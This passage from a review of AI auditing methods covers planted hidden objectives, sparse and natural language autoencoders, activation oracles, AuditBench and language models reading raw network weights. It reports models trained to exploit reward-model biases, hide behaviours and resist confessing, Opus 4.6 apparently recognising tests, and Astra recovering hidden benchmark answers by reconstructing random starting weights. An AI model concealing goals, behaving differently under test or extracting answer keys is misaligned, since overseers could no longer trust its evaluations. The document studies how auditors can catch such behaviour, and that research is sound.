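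The autoencoder was more useful when an auditor started from a recipe. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette turned up only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote its recipe were for reward-model biases. Anthropic switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

This depended on what the autoencoder had been trained on. Bricken and colleagues later had an AI agent repeat the audit. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know which documents to include in the autoencoder's training data.

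Four teams and one model are too few to measure the value of each tool, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. Training data was clearly crucial in this case, but a real model may have no small set of documents that explains its goal.

### The replication and AuditBench

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made a public replica using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Like the original, the replica exploited the held-out biases, but it was harder to get information from. Prompting the original to write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and prompting it to complete a text about an assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. Both figures were close to zero for the replica.

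A sparse autoencoder not trained on the invented documents provided one lead. One of its 20 most active features at the start of the model's answers responded when the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding pointless decimals or recommending films. The same feature responded to the invented documents. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the answer when they found this feature, and are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't.

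A broader test came from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, who trained 56 versions of Llama. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them then had one of two kinds of training against confessing. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers varied what else it could do:

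| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many pieces of text for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated test of behaviour | 30.9% |
| Editing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

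Tools that read or edit activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points.

The agent often failed even when its tools showed it a relevant feature. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Some tools also distracted the agent. For example, models edited for honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents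 may make better use of the same evidence.

An agent can also get full marks on the benchmark by describing a behaviour correctly, without working out whether the behaviour reflects a goal or just a habit.

### Activation Oracles

Auditors could avoid searching through features if a language model read the activations and answered questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this. An oracle receives a question in words, along with activations from the target model, which the researchers add to the oracle's own activations at a few placeholder tokens. It starts as a copy of the target and learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

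- questions about the instructions that the target received
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives

The source text provides the right answer in every case. The tests were harder because they required information that wasn't in the text. In one, 20 models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, and the best earlier interpretability method named it 4% of the time. For models that secretly followed a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

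In another test, models had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received only the activations for a person's name. It got about 14% of the facts right for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These scores are low, though the facts may not have been clearly present in the activations.

The oracles often guess wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't train them to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. A question can suggest a plausible answer, which makes such errors hard to notice.

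An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. An auditor could then learn just as much by reading the conversation. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text.

### Natural language autoencoders

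The pair of translators in the rhyme experiment is called a natural language autoencoder. It receives one activation and no question, and its training doesn't need anyone to know the right description. The first model writes a description z of the activation h. The second produces a reconstruction ĥ from z alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction accurate, and the researchers measure success as:

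variance explained = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always predicting the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both models start as copies of the target and are first trained on summaries of ordinary text, because without this step the descriptions were nonsense. This first stage brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

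The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any obvious clue, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents audit a model with the 52 biases. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find their root cause without the training data, which agents could not do reliably with earlier tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's output included a description of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text revealed individual biases but not the idea that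 connected them.

Some of that information may have come from the translator itself. It started as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from the same invented documents and could have mentioned reward models without getting that information from the activation. Such a mention would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence about what the model was representing as it wrote the recipe. The choice of layer also mattered, since translators trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

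The descriptions contain many false claims, and more training didn't reduce the rate. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that isn't in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

The training signal helps explain these errors. A description only has to let the second model reconstruct the activation, and the name of the wrong Korean source still points to Korean history. Removing true claims from the descriptions harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text harmed it more than removing unrelated false claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also discusses the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it.

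*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence of the same problem from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions were good enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks with several extensions to the method, including using more than one layer and token. They also found that every test score improved early in training, but long training could make some auditing scores worse.

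Readers can check a claim about Korean records against the text, but not a claim that the model wants a high score. For that they need other evidence, such as an intervention or the training data that led to the behaviour.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Sometimes an auditor has a model from both before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training, and wants to know what it changed. Diff Interpretation Tuning, which *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) introduced, takes the difference between the two sets of weights and a question about it. The fine-tuned model then answers the question itself, with the help of an adapter, a set of additions to its weights. The researchers train the adapter to answer questions about weight changes. If M is the original model, δ is the change and A is the adapter, then:

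(M + δ) + A = (M + A) + δ

On the left, the adapter lets a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. On the right, M + A is an interpreter that receives the change as an addition to its weights. Both sides are the same network, so the researchers can train one adapter and add it to many fine-tuned versions of M.

The adapter can learn only from changes for which the correct answer is known. When it describes an unfamiliar kind of change, it is extrapolating, and a wrong answer could sound just as plausible as a right one. Fine-tuning that taught a model to hide something might also affect its answers. Because the input contains only the change, the method doesn't help find a goal that the original model already had.

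### Auditing deployed models

Planted objectives and behaviours are probably easier to find than goals that arise unplanned. The auditors in Anthropic's exercise knew that the model had a flaw to find. The invented documents had also given the model an explicit concept of reward-model bias that a feature or description could capture. AuditBench's models learned their behaviours in short, separate rounds of training, which tend to change only a small and readable part of what a model represents. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might not be tied to a single concept or set of documents.

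The Russian replies show that auditors can also trace unplanned behaviour in a real model. But there they started from behaviour anyone could see. Ruling out a goal that hasn't yet affected a model's behaviour is much harder.

Developers rely heavily on behavioural tests for this, and a model may behave differently if it represents the situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to look for such representations in Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned one in its answers. The descriptions also referred to a test in 4% of ordinary coding conversations, so the lowest of these rates may be noise. The method also missed cases, since on one evaluation the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did.

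Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The argument draws on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its assessment of their alignment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In October, the evaluation group METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the effectiveness of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing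 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change. If limited capabilities are the main reason for the low risk, the same conclusion may not hold for a more capable model, even if an audit of that model finds nothing.

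## Language models that read raw weights

Most auditing tools for language models work on activations, so the auditor has to choose inputs and run the model. If only rare inputs bring out a hidden objective, the auditor may never record the activations that would reveal it. The weights determine what a network does on every input, so reading them directly could avoid this problem. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks directly, without special training.

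Four of their eight experiments tested reading, and the others were about repairing networks or writing new ones.

| What Astra examined | Question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four game-playing networks with 17,253 weights each | Which game? | 4 of 4 |
| Three image generators with 23,824 weights each | Which shape does it draw? | 3 of 3 |
| The middle layers of three small language models | Which language? | 6 of 6 attempts |
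| The same middle layers | Which attention heads copy? | Exact for all three |
| Pairs of fine-tuned language models, one of which agrees with whatever the user suggests | Which one is sycophantic? | 0 of 4 attempts |

Astra had only the printed numbers and couldn't run code when it worked on the games and the shapes, but for the middle layers it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the summary of the work makes it sound as if Astra did everything by looking at raw numbers.

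### Labelled squares on a grid

The games were simple versions on a 10 × 10 grid, and the networks had five inputs for each square. The prompt labelled these inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed how much this gives away. Each input connects to 32 units in the first layer, so 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 of the 17,253 numbers belong to a labelled square. To estimate how strongly the network responds to input i, one can combine its 32 weights into a single size:

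size of input i = √(wᵢ₁² + wᵢ₂² + … + wᵢ₃₂²)

Goedecke coloured the grid by these sizes. For Breakout, the large "agent" weights formed a horizontal line at the bottom, and for Pac-Man, the "moving objects" weights traced the maze. Goedecke thought a person who saw these pictures would immediately recognise at least three of the four games. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra gave a similar explanation for Breakout: the agent's weights lay along the bottom row, so the agent must be a paddle.

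Astra did this without a calculator, which is impressive but not unique. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompts to a much smaller model, which named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man after 46 to 65 minutes each and was still working on Freeway when Willison published the results.

Astra also seems to be good at recognising pictures from lists of numbers. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it a text file with the colour values of a small image, but not the width or height. Astra's answer, probably the jack of spades, was correct. It gave the same answer when they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94, so the answer didn't depend on the width being a round number. The task is much like identifying the contents of a memory image, and the result helps explain why Astra could easily read a grid of labelled squares.

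Maier points out that the last layer of an image generator connects directly to the pixels, so its weights already resemble the images it generates. Astra drew outlines, although the networks generate filled shapes.

### Which bytes matter and what they hold

Kundu's Atari networks take bytes of memory as input, so they don't have a visual layout. Kundu told Claude Opus 5.5 that the game was on the Atari 2600 and listed the 18 actions, but gave it no list of possible games. Claude could also answer that the network was untrained.

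| Game | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 | 84% |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 65% |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 56% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 17% |

A score of 14 out of 20 is far better than guessing, even if the guesses were limited to these four games. Claude was also more confident when it was right (71% on average) than when it was wrong (23%).

In Freeway, the player has to get a chicken up the screen and across a busy road. The main evidence was in the output biases, the constants that the network adds to each action's score. All six actions that include moving up had positive biases, between 0.076 and 0.126, which favour moving up regardless of the state of the game.

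For Breakout and Pong, Claude relied more on the memory bytes. Each byte has 64 weights leading into the network. Kundu calculated their combined size with the formula Goedecke used, without showing Claude the results. In the Breakout network, bytes 99, 109, 70, 101, 105 and 103 had the largest combined sizes. The bytes Claude had singled out matched Kundu's ranking almost exactly, so Claude was reading the weights accurately.

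But the weights don't show what byte 99 holds. Claude recalled that from published memory maps, and it cited a layout it remembered in 18 of its 30 responses. A game's programmer chooses arbitrarily where to store the ball. If Breakout had used byte 40 instead, the large weights would have been in row 40. Claude would presumably still have found them, but it wouldn't have known what they were for.

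For Ms. Pac-Man, no map Claude remembered matched the bytes that stood out, which were 1 to 3, 18, 42, 47, 116 and 118. Including two extra attempts with shuffled hidden units, Claude guessed Breakout three times, Montezuma's Revenge twice, and Frostbite and Asterix once each, never with more than 30% confidence.

Claude named the game for six of the eight shuffled networks, which Kundu had included as a control. They were a weak control, because shuffling changes the order of a byte's 64 weights but not their combined size. The two untrained networks were a better control, and Claude recognised both as untrained, one because its weights were a typical size for starting weights and its biases were exactly zero.

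An analyst can also learn what a byte holds by watching it change. In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude had to write a Breakout network from scratch without a memory map. It could test its network in up to 25 batches of 32 games and ask to see how chosen bytes changed. Claude used this evidence from the game to work out that bytes 103 and 105 give the ball's direction, and that byte 70 is a better guide for steering the paddle than byte 72, which lags behind. Bytes 70, 103 and 105 were among the six with the largest weights in the trained network.

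### When the network's shape suggests the answer

Kundu also used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). These tasks normally have different numbers of inputs and actions, so a network's shape would reveal its task. Kundu added unused inputs and extra actions so that all the networks had the same shape.

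The first version had eight inputs and four actions, as LunarLander normally does, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In the CartPole network, the extra actions duplicated the real ones, so the outputs came in matching pairs. The pairs were evidence against LunarLander, but Claude noticed them every time and took them for the spacecraft's two side engines.

The two remaining answers were correct. One input to the MountainCar network had weights as large as 17, compared with at most 0.8 for the others. Claude reasoned that an input needs such large weights if its values are tiny, and recalled that the car's velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07.

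For the second version, Kundu used ten inputs and five actions to avoid the shape of any of these tasks. But this matched a task from another collection, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts. It got the other seven right, and the difference was whether it noticed the padding:

| Claude's response | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned padding or unused inputs | 7 | 0 |
| Didn't mention them | 0 | 21 |

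The weights contain evidence of padding. An unused input is always zero, so training never changes its weights from their regular initial pattern. In one attempt, Claude looked for rows of weights that still had this pattern, concluded that only six inputs were in use, and correctly answered Acrobot.

The correct answers took between 5,600 and 28,800 tokens, compared with about 2,000 for the usual wrong answer. Claude could sometimes find the evidence, but it usually answered with a familiar match before looking hard enough.

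Claude made the same kind of mistake with image generators. When the network drew circles, Claude described handwritten digits in all seven attempts. In one attempt, it noted that the strongest units seemed to trace a ring of varying size, but it still answered digits, a common subject for small image models.

### Copying heads in an unknown language

For the language experiment, Kundu trained three small transformers on Python code, Japanese written in Roman letters, and English. Kundu then removed the layers that connect the network to particular characters, leaving about 7.1 million numbers. Claude could analyse these in Python but couldn't run any part of the network.

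Each model had one head that clearly copied, and Claude named it in all 15 attempts. Claude multiplied the heads' weight matrices together, a method from Elhage and colleagues that the prompt hadn't suggested. Claude also named some heads that copied only weakly, but every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out.

This works without knowledge of the language because copying is a relation between matrices. A head that makes the model repeat a character has much the same pattern whether the character is a letter or a bracket.

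When Kundu asked which language each model had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, with 30% to 40% confidence. It found one useful clue, the rough number of different characters in the training text, which it estimated at 75 to 100 for the Python model and 26 to 38 for the other two. But it took both ranges as signs of English and never considered Japanese written in Roman letters.

Astra had named the right language in all six attempts on the original networks. Maier notes that it was choosing among three candidates and was only 48% to 62% confident, whereas Kundu gave Claude no list of candidates. With a list, even a rough count of characters could help separate code from ordinary text, so the two results don't show that Astra is better than Claude at identifying the language.

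### Finding the sycophant

The sycophancy test comes closest to auditing a model for unwanted behaviour. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models on questions that included a hesitant suggestion from the user. In each pair, one model learned to answer correctly and the other learned to give the user's suggested answer. Claude received about 100 million weights from each model, along with the vocabulary and the layer that connects words to activations.

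Claude first noted that the size of the difference between the models couldn't show which one was sycophantic. It then measured how strongly each attention head copied answer labels, such as A to D or 1 to 4. A sycophantic model has to repeat the user's label, so Claude chose the model whose later heads copied labels more strongly. It was right in all six attempts.

This result is better than Astra's, but the evidence is limited. The two attempts on each pair relied on the same head, so there were only three independent tests, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The honest models also did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so Claude was distinguishing a model that copied suggestions from one that mostly didn't. Claude also knew that one of the models was sycophantic, and an auditor with a single model and no suspicion would have a much harder job.

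Kundu also let Claude choose texts and see where each model's attention went. Claude was again right six times out of six, and was more confident. Each time, the head it named attended much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophant, which Kundu confirmed on 200 other prompts. The heads that Claude had named from the weights alone failed this test. But Claude had claimed that those heads copied labels, and Kundu didn't test that by switching them off.

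### Moving the labels

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tests more directly where the meanings come from. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters as text, and had no tools. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 are animals.

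The last layer contains evidence of this division. Each hidden unit has one weight for each output. In seven units, the weights for the four vehicles had one sign and the weights for the six animals had the other. The next most common pattern of signs appeared in only three units. Claude found the division and correctly named the dataset.

Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, along with their weights. The network was as accurate as before, but the standard order no longer applied:

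| Output | Meaning in the standard order | Real meaning after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bird | Aeroplane |
| 4 | Deer | Car |
| 5 | Dog | Ship |
| 7 | Horse | Lorry |

Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it was reading the weights. But it concluded that the groups fitted the standard order, and it described the outputs for car, ship and lorry as four-legged animals. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. It noticed that "cat" and "dog" seemed oddly unlike each other, but never considered that someone might have changed the order.

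This was a single run, but other networks led to similar errors. Claude said that a network trained on Japanese characters had learned handwritten digits, and that three networks trained on photographs of fast food had learned CIFAR-10. Another network classified satellite images into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude found a "dark green" feature that favoured output 4. The feature did respond to green, and most of all to trees, which were output 4, but Claude called that output "frog". It also called outputs 0, 1 and 3 "bird", "cat" and "dog". These labels match the order of the six animals in CIFAR-10.

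Some of Claude's deductions about training were much better. Ahmed had stopped training some networks after only three updates. These networks keep a running estimate of how much each channel varies, which normally starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its old value with each update. After three updates, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the starting value remains. Claude found numbers close to 0.729 and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates.

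It also inferred that the Japanese characters were probably in black and white, although the prompt described the input as colour. If the red, green and blue inputs are always identical, training changes their weights by identical amounts, so any differences between them date from before training. By default, the starting weights in this layer lie between −0.192 and 0.192, so two of them can differ by at most 0.385. The trained weights for the three colours differed by no more than that. The conclusion was right, but this evidence was weaker than it looked, because two of the networks trained on colour photographs of food also stayed within the limit.

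Ahmed concluded that Claude was combining local arithmetic with remembered datasets. Claude said it had read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the layers between them. The experiment doesn't show that Claude can't follow a signal through the whole network, because Claude had no calculator and Ahmed never asked it to work out the output for a particular image.

### Exact answers and unseen photographs

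Astra has much more success when it can write programs to analyse the weights. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested it on WEBench, a set of 210 tasks that involve reading, checking, repairing or building small networks. Astra could run a network up to 50 times but couldn't train one. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 cases, or 83%, and its success depended heavily on what determined the right answer:

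| What determines the answer | All tasks | Reading tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 40 of 40 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 20 of 20 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra didn't have | 514 of 742 | 65 of 126 |

One task in the first row used a network of about 20 units that contained six counters. Astra had to say exactly how many steps each of four outputs would take to repeat. The answer could be more than 10 trillion, but a single run showed only 1,024 steps.

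A smaller invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose three counters start at 0 and return to 0 after 3, 5 and 7 steps, and an output switches on when they read 2, 3 and 2. This first happens at step 23, which leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. By the Chinese remainder theorem, it next happens 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 steps later, at step 128. Six counters with cycles of about 150 steps each can run for more than 10 trillion steps before their combined state repeats, if no two cycle lengths share a factor greater than 1.

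Astra read the length of each cycle from the weights, wrote down the conditions on the remainders and solved them. It got all 20 cases right without running the network. It must have used prior knowledge of the theorem, but this differs from a memorized fact such as what byte 99 holds, because the theorem applies to any set of counters, including those in a network that nobody has seen before.

Astra passed all 15 cases in which the networks used sine or triangle waves as activation functions. Such functions are rare in practice, so familiarity with common designs doesn't explain these results either. However, many of the networks in the first row had weights written by a program, and such networks may be tidier than trained ones.

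Naming a classifier's outputs was much harder. In one task, Astra had to match the outputs of a pet classifier, given in an unknown order, to 12 breeds. When it was given three of the names or none, it passed only 2 of 12 cases. It matched breeds to outputs by comparing weights, so swapping two breeds that look alike was enough to fail a case. As in Ahmed's experiment, the weights showed how the outputs were related but not what their names were.

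Weights can still contain a surprising amount of information about the data. In another task, someone had deleted several colour values from every small block of a photograph, and Astra had to adapt a classifier to cope without seeing any photographs. The network had stored how much the output of each of its 96 first-layer filters varied during training. A filter adds up colour values x₁, x₂ and so on with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, so:

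variance of output = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ × covariance(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Astra had the weights and the variances, so the only unknowns in the 96 equations were the covariances, which measure how colour values vary together. It solved for them and used them to estimate the missing colours from the remaining ones. It passed 49 of 50 cases.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also found that Astra sometimes got answers from the files in unintended ways. In early versions of some tasks, training had left a few of the random starting weights unchanged. Astra tried to work backwards from these weights to the random number generator in 25 cases and succeeded in 15. In one of those 15, it recreated the starting weights and read off the hidden answers. The researchers excluded these cases and rebuilt the tasks. Astra's score on the task of naming shuffled outputs then fell from four out of five to zero.

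The overall pass rate of 83% warrants some caution. The researchers wanted to find where Astra began to fail, so they made tasks harder, which lowered the rate. But they also left out 149 failures because nobody had shown that the permitted methods could solve those cases. Counting those failures would reduce the rate to 76%.

### Scores for other models

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani compared Astra with other models on ten selected tasks, using the three cases from each on which Astra had done worst.

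| Model | All 30 cases | The 15 cases with unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 57% | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 |
| Three open-weight models | 20% or less | Not given separately |

The cases were Astra's worst, which puts it at a disadvantage, so the gap between the two versions of Astra is probably smaller on typical tasks. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than the other models on the same photographs, so the limit at unseen data is partly due to the earlier model. All five commercial models solved every case in which a program had written the weights.

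A second benchmark includes ten tasks that test only reading and don't allow the model to run the network. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, asked models to identify what small networks had learned to do, to find copying heads, and to say what concept fine-tuning had taught a model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were:

| Model | Reading score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.93 |
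| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.47 |

These are minimum scores, because an automatic audit gave zero to any run that looked like cheating and nobody had yet reviewed those runs. Across the whole benchmark, the audit flagged 11 of 77 runs by Opus and only one by Sonnet, so the true difference between them could be larger. The benchmark's design also includes rearranging the networks' internal units so models can't rely on remembered positions. A model can still guess a familiar task, as Claude did with LunarLander.

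Marasini and colleagues also tested whether models could tell a blocked skill from a missing one. A language model may be bad at mathematics because it gets stuck in loops, which a small edit might fix, or because it never learned the mathematics. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly the same as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. An auditor would face a similar problem when deciding whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or just isn't showing it.

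### Training a model to read weights

General-purpose models learned to read weights as a by-product of other training, but researchers can also train a model specifically to do this. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes this approach, in which a second network takes the first network's weights as input and outputs an interpretation. Much of the earlier work predicted simpler properties, such as the network's training settings or accuracy.

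*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It resembles Activation Oracles, except that the reader model receives weights instead of activations. According to Ahmed, the reader model learns in stages and uses ordinary code for the calculation steps that don't involve the network's weights. It simulated small transformers it hadn't seen in training with up to 99% accuracy.

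Researchers can produce many small networks with known answers, so training data isn't a problem at this scale. But a language model trained to read small artificial networks may not be able to read a large model that learned from ordinary text. A language model can also simulate a network, meaning predict its outputs, without knowing what those outputs are for.

### Which part came from the weights?

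Most of the answers in these experiments combine something the model found in the weights with something it already knew:

| Answer | Found in the weights | Known already |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | The network leans towards moving up | The player in Freeway moves up |
| Breakout | Bytes 99 and 101 have large weights | These bytes hold the ball's position |
| Acrobot | Only six inputs are in use | Acrobot has six inputs |
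| "English" | Roughly how many characters the text uses | English is a common language for such models |
| "Frog" | A green feature favours output 4 | The order of the animals in CIFAR-10 |
| When the counters repeat | The counters and the lengths of their cycles | The Chinese remainder theorem |

The left-hand answers are right when the remembered fact applies to the network, and two of them are wrong because the fact didn't apply. General methods, such as the theorem or the usual starting values for weights, are useful on many networks. Facts about one game or dataset help only if the network is familiar, and an auditor looking for an unplanned goal can't assume it will be.

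One of Kundu's repair experiments was closer to a test of inferring goals. Kundu trained a LunarLander network that hovered and never landed, then gave Claude its weights, the game's source code and a recording of one attempt. Claude had to diagnose and fix the problem in a single reply. All five replies correctly said that the network kept the lander's vertical speed at zero and barely responded to its height. Claude's best edit raised the rate of landings between the flags from 0% to 85.6%. But Claude did this by disconnecting the trained units and adding a landing program it remembered from the game's software library, so the repair itself is little evidence that Claude understood those units.

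None of the replies identified why the network hovered. Kundu had changed the reward so that hovering carried no penalty and coming to rest was penalized as much as crashing, and thought that Claude couldn't have worked this out from the information it had. The weights were enough to show that the network held its vertical speed at zero, but many rewards could have taught it to do that.
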